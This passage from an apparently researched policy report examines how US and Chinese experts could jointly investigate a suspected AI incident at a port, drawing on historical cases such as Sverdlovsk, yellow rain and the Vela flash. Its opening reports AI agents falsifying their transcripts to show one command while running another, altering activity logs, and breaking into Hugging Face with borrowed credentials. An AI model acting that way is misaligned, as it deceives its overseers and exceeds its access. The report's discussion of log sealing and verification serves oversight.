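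The agents also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read them. Greenblatt counts more than 96 transcripts, over 7 percent of the set, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All of these were small trials that a reader could easily spot. Agents also altered some activity logs they could reach, but the team did not see them change the source from which OpenAI produced the transcripts, so the conclusions about Hugging Face probably stand. At the port, though, investigators would have to check whether the agents could have written to each record, as well as whether the company or a government had.

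### The ship with the wrong cargo

In another case from 2026, AI helped to produce the accusation. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 18 September 2026) described a report that circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

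According to Schuler's account of the story, an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to put the answer into the standard format for intelligence reports, so it looked like any other. Aircraft were already airborne and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials looked more closely and called off the operation. One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war".

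The story relies on four anonymous sources, and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. Some retellings have added details. Huxiu's commentary says the ship was taking the components to Iran, but The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that CNN did not specify the destination. Huxiu also credits a senior analyst who reread the report at the last moment with preventing the boarding, while the long excerpt from CNN's story in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) mentions only "officials" who "dug deeper".

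Whoever made the check was on the American side, and no cross-border network played any part. It is hard to see how one could have, because the analyst had used classified American intelligence that no Chinese expert could have examined. A Chinese shipping specialist might have produced the real manifest, but a ship smuggling weapons parts would also carry an innocent-looking one. It helped that somebody with access to the underlying intelligence rechecked it before the boarding began.

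A network might have been more useful if the boarding had gone ahead. Beijing would have wanted to know whether Washington had made a mistake or invented a pretext. To prove it was a mistake, Washington might have had to reveal what it had intercepted. An American engineer could at least have explained to Chinese colleagues how a chatbot can invent a cargo, and they would know from their own work that this happens. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* cites CNN's sources as saying that similar errors had occurred before and that the military had no common guidelines for catching them. If American experts had told their Chinese counterparts about such errors beforehand, the explanation would have sounded less like an excuse.

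Investigators at the port could make the same kind of error. With millions of log entries to read in a few hours, they would almost certainly use a model, as METR's team did. A person should trace each finding back to the raw records before anyone passes it to a leader.

### No seismometer for a data centre

To judge how serious an AI incident was, outside experts would have to rely on what the responsible party reports. Nobody can observe a data centre's logs from abroad, and no outside auditor has the right to come in and check. By contrast, seismic stations in four countries recorded the Kara Sea tremor of 1997. Huxiu draws a similar contrast with arms control, where inspectors and satellites can count warheads.

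The port's own records are the closest equivalent to a seismogram, because they show what arrived and when. But they identify only the last computer that relayed the commands. OpenAI's agents used other people's credentials and sent some requests through unrelated web services, so an investigator with only Hugging Face's records might have first suspected a bystander.

There are partial substitutes, though each requires somebody to give up a secret.

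**Sealing logs in advance.** Every hour, the American company could run that hour's log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and send the string to Beijing. Changing even one letter of the log would change the string. After an outage, the company would hand over the log for that hour and Beijing would compute the string again. If the two strings matched, nobody had altered the log since the company sent the first string.

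The company could prove that an entry belonged to the sealed log without showing Beijing every customer's records. It would hash each entry separately, then hash the results in pairs, and repeat the pairing until a single string remained. A log of about a million entries takes 20 rounds, because each round halves the number of strings. For the proof, the company would supply the entry and 20 strings, one from each round. It would also need to add a random number to each entry before hashing it, to stop Beijing from guessing what the neighbouring entries contained.

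A seal cannot prove that a log was true when it was sealed. If OpenAI had sealed its transcripts each hour, it would have sealed the falsified commands too. The company could also leave out entries. Beijing could partly check for omissions, since each command the agents gave at the port should have a counterpart in the model's replies.

Sealing a log reveals almost nothing until the company opens it. Beijing would then see one customer's instructions and the model's reasoning about them, which companies guard closely. OpenAI allowed a friendly team of three only thirty quotations, so giving a rival government complete transcripts would be a very large step. If the sealing system were already running, experts could verify the relevant entries within hours of the company finding them.

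Two national teams could analyze the incident in parallel. A Chinese team would list the commands that reached the port, and an American team would make its own list from the company's log without seeing the Chinese one. Suppose each list had 400 commands over 40 minutes, and both teams sealed their lists before exchanging them. If the commands and the times between them matched, neither side could easily have invented its list to fit the other's.

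That would establish which account had sent the commands, perhaps within a day or two. It would not clear the US government, because the log would also be genuine if an American agency had ordered the attack.

The Chinese list would show how to stop a port, and the American list would expose a customer. The teams could reveal less by exchanging only the time and a hash of each command. Identical commands produce identical hashes, so the teams could still find matches, but either team could also guess common commands and hash its guesses. MacCarthy and Schonander favour "parallel" talks, a term they take from Matt Sheehan, in which each government does its own work and shares the results without bargaining. However, they had in mind methods for assessing and reducing risks, and in July they thought the next phase of talks could not deliver even a crisis management mechanism.

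The Chinese team could test the model by building a copy of the port's booking system, repeatedly giving the same model an ordinary booking, and counting how often it broke into anything. If it did so even a few times, an accident would look much more plausible. A clean result would prove less, because after 200 runs without a break-in, the team could say with 95 percent confidence only that the true rate was below about 1.5 percent. At that rate, a shipping firm that made 10,000 bookings a month could have up to 150 break-ins a month.

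The test would also have to reproduce the conditions of the incident. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, and the attack developed from what some of them did after finding one another. A laboratory that tested one agent at a time would probably have missed it. Outsiders also could not have tested the main model, because OpenAI had never released it.

If the model ran on a company's servers, the testers would need the company's permission, and the company could watch every test. It might learn how the port's systems worked and what worried Beijing about them. Permission is also hard to get. MacCarthy and Schonander recount that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank access to its Mythos model, and that in July Washington was still restricting Mythos 5 to approved American users. Testers would reveal the least by testing downloadable models, for which there may be no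 company log to seal.

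## How do expert networks get captured?

An expert network is captured when it loses its independence to a government, company or funder that shapes its findings. For example, an AI company that decides who may test its model can choose testers who are unlikely to embarrass it. Capture can happen without bribery or lying. An honest expert who sees only the evidence one side provides may repeat that side's story in good faith, and a captured expert may still be right.

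### Five routes

Outsiders can rarely watch capture happen, but each route leaves traces.

| Route | How it shapes a finding | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of members | The side under suspicion keeps likely critics out | Who nominated the members and who could veto them |
| Control of data and access | Experts see only what that side supplies | Refused requests, and whether any outsider took samples or read raw records |
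| Funding and careers | An unwelcome finding could cost experts money, a job or future access | Employers, grants, contracts and free services |
| Fear of punishment | Experts keep quiet or repeat the official line | Colleagues who lost their posts, and delegations whose members never disagree in public |
| Sympathy with the cause of peace | Experts give a rival the benefit of the doubt because an accusation could wreck a treaty or start a war | Past campaigning, and whether they have ever reported something that hurt their cause |

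None of these signs proves capture. The Soviet seismologists who never dissented in 1959 may have been frightened, or they may have believed what they said.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city closed to foreigners. Soviet officials said the victims had eaten tainted meat. American intelligence agencies suspected that people had inhaled spores from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the city, which would have suggested that Moscow was breaking the 1972 treaty against biological weapons. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes the early evidence, including signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound and a visit to the city by the Soviet defence minister.

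The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, to help assess the case. In an interview, Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls finding the meat story plausible for a technical reason. According to textbooks, anthrax took five to seven days to cause illness, but patients had kept arriving for six weeks. A cloud of spores would have blown away, whereas bad meat could be refrigerated and eaten later. He also noticed that four villages with sick livestock lay in a straight line, and thought a highway might explain it.

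Meselson concluded in 1980 that somebody had to investigate on site, but he did not reach the site for twelve years. He met a Soviet official willing to help through Pugwash, a series of meetings where Soviet and Western scientists discussed nuclear arms, but the official withdrew after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner. A leader of an international physicians' peace movement then took a request to the Soviet health minister, and the Soviet government refused it. By September 1986 Meselson had visited Moscow and heard the official account. The State Department complained that he had not pursued "tough questions" there.

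In April 1988 he arranged for Soviet scientists to present autopsy data in the United States, and called their explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what was known about anthrax. The next year he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported their explanation.

Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, publicly blamed the military in May 1992, and Meselson's team reached the city a month later. Autopsy slides showed damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Meselson's wife, the anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, worked from a KGB list of victims and asked their families where each person had lived and worked. Nearly all the places were in a narrow strip running south from Compound 19, and the villages with the dead livestock lay farther along the same line. Weather records showed only one day when the wind had blown steadily in that direction. Researchers had also rediscovered experiments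 from the 1950s in which inhaled spores took weeks to cause illness, which removed Meselson's original objection. His team's paper, *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994), concluded that the spores had escaped from the military site.

Moscow's control of the evidence explains Meselson's mistake better than sympathy does. Soviet authorities had seized the doctors' records and chose what he saw until 1992. Sympathy may have played some part, since he cared about the treaty and reached Moscow through peace movements. But in 1986 he told American officials that the Soviet explanation was not yet satisfactory, and he kept asking for a visit that could prove him wrong. He should not have told the Senate that the evidence favoured the Soviet account when he had been able to check so little of it.

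### Yellow rain

Meselson was also a leading critic of another American accusation. In September 1981 the US Secretary of State, Alexander Haig, said that the Soviet Union had supplied its allies in Laos and Cambodia with poisons made by fungi. Refugees had described a yellow rain falling from aircraft and handed in leaves with yellow spots. A laboratory at the University of Minnesota reported fungal toxins in samples from the alleged attacks.

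In January 1982 a scientist at the British government's chemical defence laboratory found under a microscope that a sample of suspected yellow rain was mostly pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2008) reports that American officials then suggested the attackers had added pollen to keep the poison in their victims' lungs. However, the pollen came from plant families common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots contained the same mixture. A zoologist who had studied Thai honeybees recognized the spots from their description as bee droppings. In March 1984 he and Meselson watched a swarm in Thailand, flying too high to be easily seen, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more.

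The evidence of toxins did not hold up well either. The US Army's own laboratory found none in 251 samples from alleged attacks, and British, French and Swedish defence laboratories found none in theirs. In 1987 an American military intelligence report noted that the Minnesota laboratory had also reported toxins in 24 of 146 people it had tested only for comparison.

This time Washington controlled the evidence. From 1983 a joint team from the State and Defense Departments interviewed refugees again in Thailand. One man who had said he saw attacks "with his own eyes" admitted he had only heard about them. In 1985 the team reported that the information was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The US government never publicly acknowledged this finding, and the critics learned of it from telegrams released under the Freedom of Information Act.

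Meselson and Robinson were parties to the dispute. Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, gives more weight to the other side and thinks it is still unknown whether some chemical agent was used. Defenders of the accusation asked why bees that had always lived in the region would alarm people only where Soviet allies were fighting rebels. Critics replied that reports would naturally come from places where American officials were asking for them. Tucker agrees that the inquiry was badly flawed and that the officials directing it had a strong political stake in the result. The United States has never withdrawn the charge, according to ADST's *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021).

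People who dismissed Meselson as a Soviet apologist were right to doubt him about the anthrax but probably wrong to doubt him about the yellow rain. He had similar sympathies in both disputes but very different access to evidence. Australian and Canadian government scientists gave him samples of the yellow spots, and he could go to Thailand to watch the bees, whereas the Soviet government kept him out of Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton suggest that the yellow rain affair made him more sceptical of the anthrax accusation, because the same intelligence agencies had made both.

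### The search for the origin of COVID-19

In February 2020, Calisher, Carroll and 25 other scientists published a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet*. They condemned "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin, expressed solidarity with colleagues in China, and declared no competing interests.

Peter Daszak, a British zoologist, organized the letter. He ran EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that had passed about $600,000 of US government money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, according to Thacker's 2021 *BMJ* article *Covid-19*. The institute studied coronaviruses in the city where the outbreak was first detected. Daszak wanted to "avoid the appearance of a political statement", according to emails that the campaign group U.S. Right to Know obtained and reported in *Scientist with conflict of interest leading Lancet COVID-19 Commission task force*.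 Four other signatories held posts at EcoHealth. *The Lancet* added a statement of competing interests in June 2021. That September the economist Jeffrey Sachs closed a *Lancet* task force on the pandemic's origins because of its links to EcoHealth.

Readers could have taken the letter for 27 independent judgments, but five of the signatures came from one organization with a stake in the answer. None of this shows that the virus came from a laboratory, and the signatories may well have believed everything in the letter.

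WHO's own inquiry gave Beijing influence over both the team and the evidence. Under the terms of reference they agreed in July 2020, WHO and China both had to approve the international team (WHO, 2020). They promised not to exclude any hypothesis, but the initial studies they listed covered patients, animals, markets and sewage, and included no laboratory audit. WHO sent Beijing a list of ten experts in September, including Daszak, and Beijing replied two weeks later that it had no objection. The joint report by WHO (2021) and China says only that WHO assessed the members' declared interests and found that none interfered with their independence.

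The joint team had 17 Chinese and 17 international members, all with an equal say. They worked together for 28 days in early 2021, although the international members spent the first two weeks in quarantine and joined by video. Chinese researchers had carried out the underlying studies. In one, 233 health institutions in Wuhan searched 76,253 patient records for early infections, identified 92 possible cases and eventually ruled them all out. The international members could question such results and ask for further analysis, but Health Policy Watch's *WHO calls on China to co-operate* reported that later that year WHO was still seeking the raw data on the earliest cases.

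The team visited the Wuhan Institute of Virology on 3 February. It judged a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely" and rated frozen food, which could have brought the virus from abroad, a "possible" source. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, later said the laboratory theory had been ruled out too early. Beijing called it "absurd", according to South China Morning Post's *China reviewing WHO proposal for new study into coronavirus origins*. *China releases chronicle of international cooperation on WHO-convened Global Study of Origins* (2021), from the state news agency Xinhua, describes China's conduct as open and transparent.

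WHO then recruited 27 experts to a standing advisory group through an open call, instead of agreeing a list with Beijing. The group's report, WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), finds that most of the available evidence suggests the virus came from animals, but that nobody can rule out or prove a laboratory accident without more information. The group had no raw data from any source, and China, Germany and the United States had not supplied everything WHO requested. WHO's requests to China included hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients and information on safety conditions in Wuhan's laboratories (WHO, 2025).

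Choosing members differently did not reduce Beijing's control over the evidence, but the new group was more candid about what it could not know. The German virologist Christian Drosten, an author of the group's report, had signed the *Lancet* letter, so his early public stand did not keep him from supporting a more open conclusion. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, and a fourth member resigned. The report does not give their reasons, so readers cannot tell whether they acted out of disagreement or fear.

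### Who employs and pays the AI experts?

After the port outage, the people who understood the model best would work for the company under suspicion. Outside evaluators depend on the companies too. OpenAI decided what the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in could see, and gave them free use of its models. Evaluators who embarrass a company may worry that it won't invite them back, though the Hugging Face investigators published unwelcome findings anyway. An outsider could check whether an evaluator has a record of unwelcome findings, and whether companies still gave it access afterwards.

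Chinese experts have closer ties to the state. CAICT is part of the industry ministry's system, and Tsinghua is a public university. In the days around President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, scholars at Tsinghua, Fudan University and a foreign policy think tank all published arguments for working with Washington on AI risks, and the Communist Party's newspaper called those risks a shared challenge. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* notes that the scholars' views are not official policy, but sincere agreement and a coordinated signal would look the same from outside. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences had called in January for reviving the official talks, four months before the two presidents agreed to do so, which is some evidence of independence.

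Beijing has its own reasons to suspect American testers. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, which also controls exports of AI chips. In 2025 CAISI tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found them less capable and less secure than American ones. The commerce secretary cited the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. Cai Cuihong's warning against using AI security to justify restrictions also covers open-source models and cloud services, which Chinese companies offer abroad.

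The test results could be correct even if they suited American trade policy. CAISI also tests American models. Anyone can download DeepSeek's models, so a Chinese laboratory could repeat the tests and publish any differences.

### Does a broker need some loyalty at home?

An expert with no ties to her own government may be independent but useless, because nobody at home will act on what she reports. Kydd's work on mediators gives this argument some support, since a listener has more reason to believe a warning from someone who favors its side. Meselson's ties to Washington gave him access. He stayed at a CIA official's house while working on the anthrax case, another official gave him the compound's coordinates, and he kept the American embassy in Moscow informed. People at home still called him a Soviet apologist after he published what Soviet officials had told him.

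The State and Defense team in Thailand worked for the US government, but loyalty did not get its members heard either, and the government kept their doubts to itself. Experts seem most convincing when their finding is awkward for their own side. The British scientist who found the pollen worked for a close ally of the United States and had no obvious motive to undermine the US accusation. George Gao's private admission in January 2020 that the new virus was probably contagious deserved attention for the same reason.

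A broker can be openly loyal to her government, provided it does not dictate her findings. In practice, a crisis would probably require two brokers, because Washington and Beijing are unlikely to trust the same person.

### Which safeguards have worked?

Disclosure has worked mainly when somebody could compel it. Freedom-of-information requests uncovered both Daszak's emails and the telegrams from Thailand, but *The Lancet* took 16 months to correct its letter, and the telegrams emerged years after the accusation. Experts who might advise on an AI crisis would have to declare their employers, grants and free access to models before the crisis began. Readers could then see that an expert had a conflict of interest, but not how far it had affected a finding.

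Paired teams have worked when each had its own evidence. Government laboratories in several countries independently examined yellow rain samples, and all found pollen. The joint team in the 2021 study achieved much less, despite equal numbers and equal votes, because both halves relied on Chinese data. This favours parallel national analyses for the port over a joint team that shares one set of records.

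Published dissent has corrected the scientific record more often than it has changed a government's position. Meselson and his colleagues did much to discredit the yellow rain accusation but did not get Washington to retract it. The 2021 team reached all its conclusions jointly, so readers could not see whether anyone had objected to the words "extremely unlikely".

Tucker recommends agreeing on methods of investigation before anyone makes an accusation. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to enter affected areas, take samples and interview witnesses, although nobody had tested those provisions when he wrote. Neither Washington nor Beijing has granted foreign experts comparable rights over an AI company's servers or a port's control system. Each national team could still publish its findings with a list of the evidence it requested and was refused. WHO's advisory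 group did something similar in 2025 when it identified the missing records that keep it from determining whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

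## When do governments bypass their experts?

Independent experts can reach the right answer and still have no effect on a government's decision, for four main reasons. Their finding may never reach the people who decide, which is the only one of these problems a better phone line would fix. Their government may forbid them to talk to the other side's experts. Rival advisers inside the state may win the argument. Or leaders may hear the finding and act on other grounds.

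### A warning that went astray

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the Norwegian coast to study the northern lights. Officers at the Olenegorsk radar station in north-western Russia saw it climb. Its altitude and range looked like those of a Trident II, a nuclear missile carried by American submarines, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time.

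Norway's foreign ministry had notified the embassies in Oslo of the launch five weeks earlier, on 21 December. Its note gave the launch period, the number of stages and where each stage should fall. The last stage was due to land in the Arctic Ocean, about 500 kilometres from the North Pole. A radar officer who had the note could have guessed what he was tracking.

The radar crew never saw Norway's warning. According to the Nuclear Museum, a bureaucratic error probably kept it from reaching Russian officials. Someone may instead have filed it without noticing that this rocket was much bigger than the 600 or so Norway had already launched from the site. The ministry had told the embassies that they need not reply, so nobody in Oslo could tell that the warning had not reached the crew.

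An American engineer who warned Beijing about stray AI agents would face the same risks. She would need to know who reads such messages, open with whatever was unusual, and ask for an acknowledgement. Even then, the warning could stop one level below the top, as Robert Redfield's did in January 2020.

### The end of the laboratory exchanges

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists had regular contact until their governments stopped it in 1999. Hecker directed Los Alamos, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, from 1986 to 1997. His *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) describes how the contact began. In the early 1980s China let his predecessor Harold Agnew walk through the tunnels at its Lop Nur test site. Agnew took rocks home so colleagues could study how the ground there carried seismic waves. Five more Americans visited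 in 1990, three with ties to American intelligence.

According to AFSA, the association of American diplomats, these visits gave Washington information about the rock and the depth of the tunnels that later allowed more precise estimates of the yields of Chinese tests. American analysts had lacked this kind of information about Kazakhstan in the 1970s, when they overestimated Soviet yields.

In July 1994 the State Department approved an exchange programme whose main Chinese partner was the China Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which designs China's warheads. Prindle (1998), one of the programme's American managers, describes it in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*. The exchanges dealt mainly with arms control and the security of nuclear materials. Officials from six parts of the US government supervised them, and no American money went to China. In August 1997,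 18 CAEP scientists attended a workshop on how American weapons experts help their government control nuclear exports. In mid-1998 the two sides equipped a vault near Beijing with sensors, alarms and accounting software to show Chinese officials how to protect material that could be used in a bomb. Four years earlier, when Hecker visited the institute that hosted this demonstration, its security practices were "lax or non-existent".

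China withheld some information. The institute that analysed its nuclear tests refused to join a seismic study of mining blasts because the data might have revealed the size of past tests. While Hecker was visiting CAEP in October 1994, his hosts tested a weapon at Lop Nur without telling him.

The espionage charges began with a Chinese informant who approached the CIA in Taiwan in 1995 with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. Investigators suspected that the information came from the American weapons laboratories. A U.S. House committee led by Christopher Cox, originally investigating satellite launches, took up the case in October 1998. Its classified report of January 1999 concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American warheads. In March, newspapers reported the charges, and Los Alamos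 fired Wen Ho Lee, a Chinese American scientist. Prosecutors never charged him with espionage, and he later pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling restricted information.

The Cox Report also suggested that contacts between the two countries' weapons scientists had been uncontrolled. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* disputes this, citing elaborate controls from the beginning. The formal programme's workshops started in 1996, after the informant had come forward. This timing makes the programme a less likely source but does not rule out the earlier visits.

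In April 1999, a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reported to the director of the CIA that China had obtained classified weapons information by spying and had probably sped up its own work as a result. The panel thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It also recommended assessing the value of the scientific contacts before giving them up. According to Hecker, the government ignored that advice.

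American agencies and Congress discouraged further contact, and Beijing cut ties with the American laboratories. A few years later, both sides wanted to resume. General Qian Shaojun, who oversaw Chinese weapons research, asked for a letter stating that the past exchanges had been legal and mutually beneficial. The responsible American official could get Washington to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". Qian refused to drop the word, partly because the Cox Report had humiliated his scientists. Many Chinese people had believed the report, and even the scientists' friends and relatives seemed to think that the country's nuclear pioneers had merely copied others' work.

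The two countries resumed work on civilian nuclear security, including the protection of radioactive sources near the sites of the 2008 Beijing Olympics, and Hecker ran workshops from Stanford University with Chinese weapons experts. But the direct link between the weapons laboratories has never recovered. Washington lost one of its few views inside the Chinese weapons programme, and the laboratories' early discussions of warhead safety and how to verify a test ban stopped.

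Hecker also believes that continued contact could have prepared the way for arms control talks, but this is harder to show. China has since built an arsenal of perhaps 600 warheads, and nothing suggests that conversations among scientists would have prevented this buildup.

### Two panels and one flash

On 22 September 1979 an American Vela satellite, built to detect nuclear tests, recorded a double flash over the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. Three scientists, including Agnew and the physicist Richard Garwin, reviewed the data for the CIA. They concluded that the signals were consistent with a nuclear explosion, according to a summary published in *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016). Garwin put the odds at two to one in favour of a test, but suggested that a larger group look for other causes.

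President Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, then appointed eight scientists, including Garwin, under the engineer Jack Ruina. Press asked them to consider whether a natural event or a fault could have produced the signal. They had good reasons to doubt that it came from a nuclear explosion. The satellite was more than two years past its design life, its two light sensors disagreed about the second flash, and aircraft had found no radioactive debris. In spring 1980 the panel concluded that the flash was probably not a nuclear explosion and that a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite.

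Many government specialists disagreed, including scientists at the nuclear weapons laboratories. The Naval Research Laboratory analysed underwater sounds from that day and traced them to the area around South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, said such sounds were unique to nuclear tests at sea, and called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations". A December memorandum by the US Director of Central Intelligence (1979) also treated the event as a nuclear explosion, but it isn't evidence either way, because the White House had asked for that assumption.

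Carter had reason to prefer the panel's answer. The chief suspects were South Africa and Israel, and six months earlier he had brokered a peace treaty between Israel and Egypt. A finding that Israel had tested a nuclear weapon would have raised the question of sanctions under American nonproliferation law. Burr and Cohen believe that the flash was a nuclear test, but the naval laboratory's report was still secret when they wrote, and they could not explain why Garwin had changed his mind. The panel may simply have found the evidence too weak.

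The panel's view prevailed in public, but Carter wrote in his diary in February 1980 of a "growing belief among our scientists" that Israel had carried out a test. So the dissenters' view had reached him, but he took no action against Israel.

After the port outage, a joint finding by American and Chinese experts would also be one of several reports. A security agency could ask a second team only whether an attack was possible. The answer is nearly always yes, and the agency could give the leadership that answer instead of the joint finding.

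### Heard and set aside

An expert can have excellent access and still have little influence. Hecker travelled to North Korea seven times between 2004 and 2010, visited its nuclear sites, and briefed every American administration from George W. Bush's to Joe Biden's. He thinks his assessments had little effect on policy.

This kind of sidelining is the hardest to identify from outside, because a president who ignores a briefing may make the same decision as one who weighs it carefully against an ally's objections. Only records of what the president said at the time could show the difference, and they usually stay secret for decades.

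### Limits on AI contact in 2025 and 2026

Beijing has restricted AI experts mainly by controlling their travel. In early 2025 officials told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid the United States. Timsina (2025) reports in *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* that officials feared travellers would give away secrets and that Washington would detain them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) describes this as advice from officials in several technology centres, not a formal ban. People who went anyway had to report in detail whom they had met, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Authorities Instruct AI Entrepreneurs to Avoid Visiting the US*.

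The controls then became stricter. *怕都跑去美國？* (黃, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of a Bloomberg report, says that some top AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed permission to go abroad since early 2026, and that by September some executives' spouses and children needed it too. CISTEC's *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026) says that in March the authorities reportedly barred the head of Manus, a Chinese AI company that Meta was buying, from leaving the country.

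Since 15 September, national rules have allowed China to stop people from leaving the country if they break technology export rules and may endanger its technological security. 宋 and 管 (2026) stress in *841 号令深度解读*, a law firm's analysis, that this creates no general requirement for permission. It is unknown how widely officials will use the power. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian says outsiders will learn that only from cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

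The demands for permission and for reports on contacts are documented, but their effect on safety dialogues is much less clear, and nobody has published a count of cancelled meetings. The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue still met in Munich in February, but its Chinese members are largely scholars. The controls fall mainly on company staff, who would know the most about a Chinese model after an incident. An engineer might also hesitate to explain a model over the phone for fear that officials would treat the explanation as a technology export. Travel restrictions could change where the dialogues meet, as they did for the nuclear workshops. After 2013 Beijing severely restricted foreign travel by the Chinese participants, so the two sides met almost entirely in China.

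There is less evidence about American limits on AI research contact. A recent House report, *Containment Breach*, accuses the Department of Energy of letting China exploit American research, and Hecker finds it alarmingly similar to the Cox Report. A House report cannot forbid contact, but it can make officials more cautious. American visa refusals and cuts in funding and staff have reduced contact between health experts, but it is unclear how much similar barriers affect AI researchers.

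Accusations of distillation, or training one model on another's output, are the closest parallel to the Cox affair. On 8 September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Beijing called the charge "groundless". *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that senior officials of the two countries still met 12 days later and agreed to continue talking about AI.

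So the charges did not stop official talks, but they could discourage contact between engineers, who may now also be under suspicion at home. According to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), China's internet regulator is investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot passed users' queries to Claude, Anthropic's model. Washington also risks offending the engineers it would need in a crisis, as it once offended Qian's scientists.

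American controls on advanced chips restrict goods rather than conversations, and their documented effect is on the official agenda. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American side excluded the controls from discussion at the September meeting, although Beijing has consistently wanted to reopen them. If Beijing made safety talks conditional on talks about chips, an issue its delegates pressed in Geneva in 2024, experts on both sides might have nobody to meet. That has not happened so far.

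### The governments' reasons

Governments sometimes have good reasons to bypass their experts. The Jeremiah panel found espionage, and the American visitors to Lop Nur brought back information that helped Washington measure Chinese weapons.

Supervision can reduce the risk of spying, but it can also weaken ties between experts. Hecker complains that his laboratory lost its close ties with Chinese weapons designers after committees in Washington narrowed the exchange programme. Those designers would have had the most influence in Beijing on questions about a Chinese weapon.

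Experts are also unelected, so American voters cannot remove them as they can a president who starts a needless confrontation or leaves an attack unanswered. A technical finding cannot settle how much risk a country should accept, as the test-ban seismologists discovered. Engineers could estimate the chance that the port outage was an attack, but the leadership would have to decide whether that chance was low enough to hold back.

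Leaders may reject experts' advice without doing anything improper, but it becomes a problem when they want the finding itself to change. In 1979, a firm finding that Israel had tested a nuclear weapon would have confronted Carter with sanctions he did not want, and everyone involved knew this. A rule that Washington or Beijing must retaliate once experts confirm an attack would put the same pressure on the people reading the port's logs.

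Each government could also decide now which of its engineers may speak to the other side in an emergency, and about what. Otherwise a security official would have to decide during the outage, when refusing permission would be safest for his career.

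## What does the official US-China incident channel offer, and how could experts work inside it?

The incident channel that the US and China agreed to set up in September 2026 is the obvious place to settle which engineers may speak. Each government has published only one sentence about it, so most details that would matter in a crisis are either undecided or secret.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

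Official talks on AI started badly at Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans came to discuss extreme risks and the Chinese came to discuss export controls. Singer notes that Washington rejected any "chips for safety" trade, in which it would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments, and thinks it should reject such a trade again. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, finds an echo of this agreement in Beijing's later statements about AI in general.

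President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 reopened the subject, but the participants described the result differently. According to Karson and Koh, China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Trump mentioned "guardrails", while US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and expected discussions to start within four to eight weeks.

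Agreement on the channel took about four months. Asia Times (2026) reported that in July Chinese state media and commentators were attributing American interest in talks to fear of losing the AI race. On 20 September Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng at a bank's offices in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Stanciuc wrote the next day that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal, but it had accepted by the end of that week.

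The two governments announced the agreement separately, the White House (2026) in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* and the Chinese foreign ministry (2026) in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*.

| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI Dialogue |
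| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
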